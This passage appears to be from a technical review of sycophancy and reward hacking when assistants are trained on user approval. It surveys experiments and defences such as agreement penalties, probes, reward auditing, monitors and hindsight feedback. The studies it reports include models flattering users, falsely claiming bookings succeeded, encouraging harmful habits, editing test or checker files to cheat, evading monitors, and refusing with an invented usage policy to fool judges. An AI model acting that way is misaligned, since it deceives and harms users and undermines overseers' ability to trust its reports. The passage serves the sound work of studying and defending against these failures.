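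The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the predicted direction. The two instructions produced answers that differed in style as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. Some prompts are also poor tests of truth, such as one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

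### A penalty for agreement

If the gap causes the problem, subtracting it from the reward should stop the problem. Shapira and colleagues ask which policy stays closest to the ordinary result of training, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, while endorsing false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training produces it if the developer replaces the reward on prompts with a false belief by

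r − λA, with λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. In the running example, λ is 0.5 for every β, which cancels the advantage of endorsement and leaves the share at 30%. Where training would already reduce endorsement, λ is zero and the reward is unchanged.

The guarantee is only that training won't make sycophancy worse. An assistant that endorsed 30% of false beliefs before training will still endorse 30% afterwards. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers propose a single value for all of them. This holds endorsement steady only on average, so it could rise on some topics and fall on others.

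The penalty is also hard to apply. The developer must know which users hold a false belief, or the assistant will learn to contradict users who are right. Nobody has checked the users' beliefs in thumbs-up data, and checking a plan like the kiosk requires someone to do the arithmetic. The developer also needs a detector of agreement that stays accurate while the assistant trains against it. Otherwise the assistant can earn a high reward by endorsing the plan in a way the detector misses, for example by discussing only its advantages. The researchers did not test their correction, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

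### Mixed results from Anthropic's preference model

The theory allows the same reward to increase sycophancy on some tasks and reduce it on others, and earlier experiments found this. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They measured three behaviours:

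- feedback sycophancy: judging an argument more favourably when the user claims to like it;
- answer sycophancy: shifting a factual answer towards the user's tentative guess;
- mimicry: analysing a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user gave that name, although the model knows the right one.

Under the same preference model, best-of-N sampling with up to 32 drafts reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry, but feedback sycophancy and mimicry both rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The two experiments used different starting models, and the covariance depends on what the starting model tends to write. The formulas also treat each prompt separately, whereas reinforcement learning changes one set of parameters for all prompts, so a habit rewarded on one task can spread to another.

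The preference model's scores also depended on whether a correction explained the mistake. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive sycophantic answers, each the best of 4,096 drafts, with truthful ones. The preference model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. A developer can therefore shrink the reward gap without changing the reward, by teaching the starting model to explain its corrections before reinforcement learning begins.

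When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before each conversation in the preference model's input, best-of-N sampling with the same preference model consistently chose less sycophantic answers. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Sycophancy from a reward for correct answers

A model can become sycophantic even when approval is not part of its reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, and the researchers varied how often the suggestions were right. When they were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the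 time, or absent, changing the wrong suggestion had almost no effect on its answers.

On a question with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so a model that is weak at arithmetic scores higher by following it. A larger assistant could also learn to follow suggestions on questions that are hard for it, because users are often right. Training prompts should therefore include plenty of mistaken users, even when the reward measures only accuracy.

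The researchers tracked the change with a formula known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. For a behaviour that can be read from the answer itself, it is

change in one training step = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the behaviour in an answer and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. This extends the covariance argument from an ideal end point to each step of real training. Added up over 100 steps, the estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy. However, a developer can calculate ω only after the step has happened, so the equation explains a change and cannot forecast one. In a simulation, the researchers also confirmed that a behaviour absent from every possible answer does not grow, however well it would go with the reward.

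### Over-optimisation curves

Knowing the direction still leaves open how far a developer can push before the assistant gets worse overall. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the gold score, which stood in for human judgement in their experiments. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies. Then

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b × d)

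reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The constant a sets how quickly the score rises at the start, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation lowers it. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-N score peaks at d = 2 and returns to the starting model's score at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 150 drafts.

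The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so an assistant could be optimized further against them before its true score began to fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger assistant started with a higher true score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

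A KL divergence limit that is safe for one method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and also more before over-optimisation began. Methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the assistant's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

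Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The expected gain from picking the best of n random draws from a bell curve grows as the square root of log n. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, which limits how good a choice it can support. The KL budget, K, sets a separate limit, and the smaller of the two applies. A developer should therefore let K grow with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, K can rise by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence before it risks over-optimisation.

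Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the rule when the researchers added noise to the labels for their smallest reward model. The slow growth is therefore better established than the square root. Because the gold model's labels were again correct by definition, the rule leaves out any bias that raters share.

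### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose errors in the reward model give each answer the assistant produces before this training a 1/t² chance of earning a reward above t. The assistant could learn to give answers with rewards above 100,000 once in every 10,000 replies and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average reward by at least 10 without benefiting users, yet the KL divergence would be only about 0.0013, so the penalty would be very small. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, which counts as light-tailed, raising the average by 10 through rare, extreme rewards would require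 a KL divergence of about 10, however extreme those rewards were.

The researchers prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper bound. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates flattery makes its errors on a particular kind of answer.

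Tests on two open reward models suggested that their reward distributions have light tails. The rewards mostly looked close to a bell curve, and a search for text with extremely high rewards found nothing worth exploiting. Using the highest-scoring text found in 1% of replies would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models may differ. They also note that a policy of rare, extreme hacks is only one of many that score well, so training may not find it.

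Training on the predicted probability of a thumbs-up gives a developer some protection against extreme rewards, since a probability cannot exceed 1 and so cannot have a heavy tail. Training can still amplify agreement if responses that agree with the user tend to receive higher rewards, even when none of those rewards are extreme.

### A check to run before training

The covariance result lets the developer predict which behaviours training will amplify using only the starting model and the reward. For the kiosk plan, the developer samples 100 answers from the starting model and has someone label each as enthusiastic or critical without seeing its reward. Suppose 20 are enthusiastic, and the reward model gives them an average 0.7 probability of a thumbs-up, against 0.5 for the critical ones. If rewards vary little within each group, training at a β of 10 would raise the enthusiastic share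 from 20% to about 65%.

The developer should score the answers with the full reward used in training, because other parts of it can reverse the result. If a correctness reward adds 0.3 to every critical answer, the gap becomes −0.1 and the predicted share falls to 8%. A single plan is also weak evidence, so the developer needs many conversations of each kind. Some should include good plans, because an assistant that criticised everything would pass a test made only of bad ones.

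Averages can miss a rare, high-scoring type of answer that becomes dominant under strong optimisation. If one in a hundred endorsing answers is of that type, a sample of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none. Reading the highest-scoring answers individually helps, as does best-of-N sampling with increasing N, which shows what the reward favours at the extremes without any training. If the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, the developer can instruct it to, as Shapira and colleagues did. The developer should then match the two sets of answers for length and tone, and still estimate the starting share from uninstructed answers.

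The prediction also goes out of date as the assistant changes, because it starts giving kinds of answer that were not in the first sample. Repeating the check on versions of the model saved during training will show whether the gap has grown or changed sign.

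## Limiting how hard training pursues approval

Meta has published the fullest account of training a live assistant to win approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to a predicted heart reaction, then gave each version to real users.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and related to long-term satisfaction. Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. To test the link with satisfaction, the researchers checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for first-day use, users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and a higher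 thumbs-down rate went with 7% lower odds. These comparisons between users don't show that an assistant that draws more hearts will keep more people, because cheerful users may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million messages, 10% of which had hearts. Given one unseen message with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted message higher 85% of the time. The researchers also ran ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates they had produced in live A/B tests. However, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. The researchers thought it was probably useful only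 for improving tone and style.

The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards. Helpfulness, scored by a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, safety had 0.3, and hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. The training repeatedly selected the best of four drafts, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Each version answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

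| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts (95% confidence interval) | | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The confidence intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user may send many prompts. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the gain at a weight of 0.1 could be close to zero. The gain at 0.3 is much more secure. The fall in helpfulness is easier to interpret as a difference than a percentage, because only differences between scores have meaning in the Bradley-Terry model. A drop of 0.25 implies that annotators would choose the new answer over the old one about 44% of the time.

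Training on hearts made the assistant more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, but its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In some conversations with the version that had a weight of 0.3, the user typed gibberish and the assistant replied with one farewell after another.

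Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded the assistant for ending conversations. Farewells and hearts go together partly because the user already has what they came for, so an earlier farewell gives them nothing more. The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. A more accurate predictor would not have fixed the problem, because more hearts did not mean that users benefited more.

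Farewells also explain little of the rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" receive hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share by two percentage points adds only about 2% to the total, while Meta measured a 28% rise. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which a word count couldn't detect. The experiment doesn't show how much of that warmth helped anyone.

### Smaller weights and earlier stopping

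Meta's own remedy was to compare several weights and prefer a moderate one. Han and colleagues found this effective at limiting over-optimisation, and they saw no repetitive farewells in the version with a weight of 0.1. But that version still used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, so the smaller weight reduced the habit but did not remove it. Each training run also took 256 high-end processors one to two days, and each live test exposed real users to a version that might be worse.

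Stopping early works in a similar way. The developer saves copies of the assistant during training and keeps one from before its true quality began to fall. This requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward and checked regularly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that when the decline begins depends on the behaviour. When the flaw in the reward was a preference for long answers, true performance peaked early. With sycophancy, reward and true performance rose together for much of the training before they separated, so a few checks early in training would have missed the problem.

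The independent measure can also have the same weakness as the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with language models as judges. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, provided the "gold" scores, and the researchers trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the assistant's training reward rose while its gold score fell, as in the earlier experiments. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose too, so the training appeared to have succeeded.

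The researchers then read the answers. The assistant had learned to refuse the request, claim that it broke an invented usage policy, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test of creative writing, where the small assistant beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A user who had asked for a short story would have been less satisfied with a made-up policy. A developer who planned to stop training when either judge's score began to fall would have continued.

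### Helpfulness as a constraint

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh a loss of helpfulness. Suppose the enthusiastic answer about the coffee kiosk scores 0.2 higher than the critical one on approval and 0.1 lower on helpfulness. The enthusiastic answer gets the higher total whenever approval has more than half the weight of helpfulness.

Han and colleagues suggest that training instead pursue hearts only among answers that already have a high helpfulness score. They expect a helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score when the user is ready to leave and a low score when it is the tenth in a row. They did not test this approach, but it could have made a large difference, because Meta trained each reward on its own set of prompts and the answers trained for hearts apparently received no helpfulness score.

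A common way to impose a constraint is to let the weight on helpfulness, λ, adjust itself during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (minimum helpfulness − current average helpfulness))

While average helpfulness is below the minimum, λ grows and helpfulness counts for more. Once the average is above the minimum, λ shrinks. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used the same device to cap the part of a reward they had traced to hacking. In a test of excessive length, ordinary training produced answers that were longer and worse than an alternative 42% of the time. The cap reduced this to 15%, and a fixed penalty to 16%. The cap's main advantage was therefore that nobody had to tune the penalty.

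A constraint on the average helpfulness score still allows harm in rare conversations, because the assistant can earn a good average on routine questions while flattering the few users who are planning to sign a bad lease. A minimum score for every answer would prevent this, but it would have to vary with the question, since a score that is easy to reach on a spelling question may be out of reach on a hard legal one. The helpfulness score is also a proxy. If it comes from annotators who like to see the assistant agree with users, an enthusiastic answer about the lease may pass.

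### KL penalties and ensembles of reward models

A KL penalty limits every change from the starting model, including improvements. Using the same small models for both measurements, Beigi and colleagues counted how often an assistant abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed and scored how helpful it was. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness |
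|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without protection | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With several reward models, averaged | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| With a reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| With Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The KL penalty prevented about two-fifths of the rise in sycophancy, but also about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. That may be an acceptable tradeoff if the developer has no better option. But Liu and colleagues did not find that a KL penalty improved performance in the experiments with judges, so they trained without one by default.

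*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the KL penalty can fall short because training still maximises a faulty proxy, even if the model stays close to where it started. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues for correcting the reward itself. It also notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning use no KL penalty, so a developer who reuses a modern training recipe should check whether it includes one.

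In a variant called a reference reset, the current assistant periodically replaces the starting model as the point from which the penalty measures distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. It attributes the improvement to each reset keeping the assistant near answers for which the reward model has so far proved reliable. But repeated resets also let the assistant move a long way from where it began. If the reward in approval training favours flattery at every stage, each reset makes the flattery learned so far part of the new reference, so the penalty no longer discourages it.

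An ensemble reduces the accidental errors of a single reward model. The developer trains several reward models separately and averages their scores. If one model happens to overrate answers with bullet points and the others don't, averaging reduces the error. With n models whose errors are independent and equally large, it divides the variance of the error by n. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share, such as overrating praise because they were trained on the same clicks.

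The table fits this account. The ensemble reduced sycophancy to 49.8%, still well above the starting level, and lowered helpfulness more than the KL penalty did. A related method searches for answers on which reward models disagree. It also missed many cases of sycophancy, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to shared bias in the training data. An ensemble also takes more compute, because every model has to score every draft.

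### Penalising a sycophancy direction

The agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues requires a detector that can recognise agreement during training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built such a detector from the reward model itself. As a reward model reads an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, which amounts to measuring how far the activations lie in one particular direction. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to separate sycophantic answers from others and subtracted its output, S, from the reward:

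new reward = r − λS

They set λ so that, on a sample of comments about poems, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples, but the choice of examples mattered. A probe trained only on matters of opinion learned to treat any agreement as sycophantic, and would have penalised an assistant for agreeing that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions with known answers, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. The final probe classified 94% of test examples correctly.

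To test the penalty, the researchers asked a language model, OpenChat-3.5, to comment on poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. The researchers used GPT-4 to rate the warmth of the comments and measured how much it changed with the user's stated opinion. Using UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, to choose the best of up to 32 drafts made the comments depend more on the user's opinion, while the same selection with the penalty made them depend less on it.

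With a second reward model, Starling-RM, selecting drafts by the ordinary reward unexpectedly reduced sycophancy, and adding the penalty reduced it faster. Papadatos and Freedman suggest this may be because Starling-RM learned from a language model's preferences instead of people's, or because, with 7 billion parameters, it was too small to learn that people like agreement. Yet Starling-LM, an assistant trained by reinforcement learning against this reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. Sharma and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between draft selection and reinforcement learning in Claude 2. A developer should therefore test whether a reward favours flattery before adding a penalty, and repeat the test with the optimisation method planned for the real training.

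The penalty worked when the researchers used it to choose among drafts, but they never trained an assistant against it, which would be a harder test. Over thousands of updates, an assistant could learn flattering phrases that the probe does not detect. It is also unclear how much the penalty reduces other aspects of quality. The method requires access to the reward model's activations, which outside auditors will rarely have.

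### Auditing the learned reward

Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method of Beigi and colleagues, searches for such phrases deliberately. It has two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers train a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means. At the same time, they train a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's activations. The Hacker also earns reward when the Auditor misses an exploit, so the exploits become harder to recognise during training.

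A high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good, so the researchers need a rule for choosing examples of exploits. They use the preference data to find the direction in which activations change from the rejected answer to the preferred one. They suspect a Hacker answer if it scores well above the preferred answer but its activations differ from the rejected answer's in a different direction.

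In the second stage, the researchers train the real assistant and multiply each reward by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. A γ of 2 worked best for sycophancy. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with the average Auditor score keeps 79% of its reward, and an exploit with the average score keeps 4%. The method needs positive rewards, such as a predicted probability of a thumbs-up, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would improve it.

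On the test in the table above, the method brought sycophancy almost back to its starting level and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor, reduced sycophancy less and kept less of the gain. An Auditor trained only on excessive length still reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. One trained only on coding exploits reduced it to 54.8%, so protection learned on code carried over less well to conversation.

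These are the best results of any method in that comparison, but the sycophancy test used factual questions, where the researchers could check who was right. They acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data itself, which is a serious limit for approval training. In Meta's data, users did give hearts to farewells, so an Auditor that took hearted messages as its examples of genuine quality would have let the farewells through. The method can stop an assistant from exploiting errors in predicted clicks, but it protects much less when the clicks themselves reward the wrong behavior.

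*IR³* infers the reward from how training changed the probabilities of an assistant's answers, since training favours answers with higher rewards. If the share of enthusiastic kiosk answers rose from 20% to 40% at a β of 1, they must have earned about one point more than the critical ones. Beigi and colleagues estimate the reward by training a model to pick out the trained assistant's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the starting model. They need samples from both assistants but no access to the original reward model, which makes the method attractive to an outside auditor.

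The researchers then break the estimated reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each answer by a small number of active features. Each feature adds or subtracts a known amount of reward. They compare known hacks with ordinary answers and flag the features that add unusually large amounts of reward to the hacks. For excessive length, the flagged features corresponded to verbosity, restatement, needless caveats and padding. A developer can retrain the assistant with these features removed, penalised or capped.

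In a synthetic test, penalising them reduced the gap between the proxy score and the true score from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.42 for a KL penalty. In a test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The researchers did not test sycophancy. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so someone must already have noticed the problem. Meta could easily have collected 100 pointless farewells, but examples of warmth that users enjoyed without benefiting from it would have been much harder to collect.

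### Penalising hacks during training

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and add a monitor, which checks answers during training and penalises the ones that look like hacks. The monitor can be a language model acting as judge or a probe on the assistant's activations. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested both on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a coding task, a medical chat and a biography-writing task.

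Most of their experiments used the coding task, in which the model could cheat by overwriting the tests of its own program. Simple penalties gave little protection there, because the model often learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. From these experiments the researchers drew advice on designing a monitor:

- Choose a judge that stays accurate while the assistant trains against it. Four judges did about equally well on a test before training, but the more capable ones tended to hold up better during it.
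- Set the monitor to catch most hacks, even if it also flags some honest answers.
- Balance the size of the penalty. A small one had no effect. With a probe, a very large one sometimes produced a model that gave only wrong answers.
- With a probe, discard the flagged answers instead of penalising them.
- Include easier problems. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones.

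The medical chat is the closest of the three tasks to training on approval. A patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. When the suggestion is wrong, agreeing with it therefore earns more on average than an honest attempt if the model would find the right diagnosis less than half the time. This may be one reason easier problems help, since an assistant that can often earn the full reward honestly has less to gain from agreeing.

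In this task, a simple probe did not reduce sycophancy and a simple judge reduced it somewhat. After the researchers applied their advice, the probe cut sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points and the judge by 23.2. Both reductions brought sycophancy down to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreement. The probe lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the judge did not lower it. In the biography task, where the hack was inventing details, the improved judge again worked well, but the improved probe reduced the hacking by only 9 points.

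The medical result is encouraging because a monitor suppressed sycophancy in conversation while the reward still favoured it. But in that experiment a physician's answer settled who was right, and there is no such reference answer for whether a reply encouraged a grieving user too much. The researchers warn that hacks in real products will be more varied and harder to define. Williams and colleagues, who trained assistants on simulated user feedback, also tried using judges to filter the training data.

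*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties with prevention, on coding tasks only. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, and could cheat by editing the file that checked the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated more than 96% of the time.

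Several remedies brought cheating below 20%, with different side effects. Instructions not to tamper with the tests damaged honest performance, and the strictest version reduced correct solutions to zero. Penalties for cheating let the model keep improving at the real task. Removing the cheating examples before training began worked best, keeping cheating near zero throughout while the model solved about 78% of the problems.

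Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond code. The penalty needed only a program to detect when the model had edited a file, but flattery leaves no such trace. The finding about starting data may apply more readily outside code, although strong optimisation can still amplify any flattery that remains.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

The remaining method changes what the evaluator knows when giving feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately is rating their prediction of how things will turn out. The advice shapes that prediction, so an assistant can earn a higher rating by raising the person's hopes. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the user makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the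 simulated outcome.

The main experiment simulated a shop. An assistant could see the features and prices of three products, and a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers measured the customer's true benefit directly: −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings.

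With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and in the same example the assistant said that no product met the requirement. Hindsight ratings also improved true benefit in restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

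The researchers then had 200 people each shop with the help of one of the two trained assistants. Each person rated the assistant after deciding and again after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
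| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings. An A/B test based on thumbs-up clicks would probably have shown no difference between them, although one led far more people to regret their decision.

The method addresses the gap between what pleases users and what benefits them, which KL penalties and ensembles do not. Its theory depends on the simulator not seeing what the assistant said. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but the assistant can't improve a simulated television's picture by praising it. The simulator's systematic errors can still affect training. For example, if simulated bold ventures succeed too often, the assistant will learn to recommend them.

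The shop was also an easy case, because a table of features showed whether the customer had chosen well. To rate advice about the kiosk, the simulator would have to predict how much coffee a village of 800 people would buy, and to rate advice about a quarrel with a friend, it would have to predict how the friend would react. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation. Training on the shop improved results on separate tests of truthfulness but had little effect on a sycophancy test. The rate on that test was 68.5% before training, 66.7% after it, and 70.0% after training on immediate ratings.

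### What each method needs in advance

Each method depends on something the developer must know or have before training starts, and this often decides which of them is practical.

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller weight on approval | A measure of user benefit that does not share the reward's bias | Meta's live product |
| Earlier stopping | The same measure, repeated throughout training | General requests, factual questions, answer length, code |
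| Helpfulness as a constraint | A reliable helpfulness score and a minimum acceptable level | Not tested for approval; a similar ceiling worked on answer length |
| KL penalty | A starting model worth staying close to, and a way to choose the penalty's strength | General requests, factual questions, answer length, code |
| Ensemble of reward models | Reward models whose errors differ | Factual questions, answer length, code |
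| Linear probe penalty | About 400 labelled answers, some with known facts, and access to the reward model's activations | Comments on poems, by choosing among drafts |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A fixed reward model with accessible activations, and preferred answers that are truly good | Factual questions, answer length, code |
| *IR³* | Answers from before and after training, and 100 to 500 examples of the hack | Answer length, excessive refusals, a synthetic test |
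| Monitor with penalties | A general description of hacking, and labelled answers for setting the threshold | Mostly code; also medical chat and biographies |
| Filtering the starting data | A reliable check of every example | Code only |
| Simulated hindsight | Enough facts to simulate what follows from the advice | Shopping, restaurants, choice of courses |

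## Finding harm aimed at a small group of users

An assistant can seriously harm a few users while treating nearly everyone else well, and its average scores will hardly change. Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that training on user approval can produce such an assistant without anyone intending it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and rewarded it based on thumbs ratings from simulated users.

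### Training on simulated thumbs

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs data. The researchers repeated four steps:

1. The current model responds to a batch of new opening situations, typically 160.
2. A language model playing the user rates each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers discard the rest.
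4. KTO makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely.

The ratings were a workaround because the language models were bad at imitating users who click only occasionally. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations in four settings, so the assistant never got the same one twice in a run.

| Setting | The conversation | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
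|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger | Support for the harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | No mention of an error | To claim success, ask for more details, or talk the user out of booking |
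| Advice on risky actions | An undecided user asks whether to try something such as smoking, then reports back | Advice that led the user to take the risk and enjoy it | To play down the risks, so that more users took them |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | Agreement with those views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also rated the answers in three of the settings. The researchers found it too unrealistic for advice on risky actions, so they used GPT-4o-mini in that setting, where it also predicted whether the user would go ahead with the action.

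At first every user was gameable, meaning harmful or deceptive answers could win their approval. The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Two of the settings made harm easier to learn than it might be in a real product. The booking tool consistently failed, and the assistant's instructions included a note that users would not see the error. In the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They wanted to show that harm can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does.

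### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people who talk to a therapy-style assistant would rather hear a hard truth than be encouraged in a habit they want to break, so the researchers split the users in this setting into two groups. A gameable user might want the assistant to approve of their overspending, for example, while other users wanted it to tell them to stop. The assistant could not see what each user wanted, only notes about them, like a memory of earlier conversations. These notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the assistant, and the others as independent.

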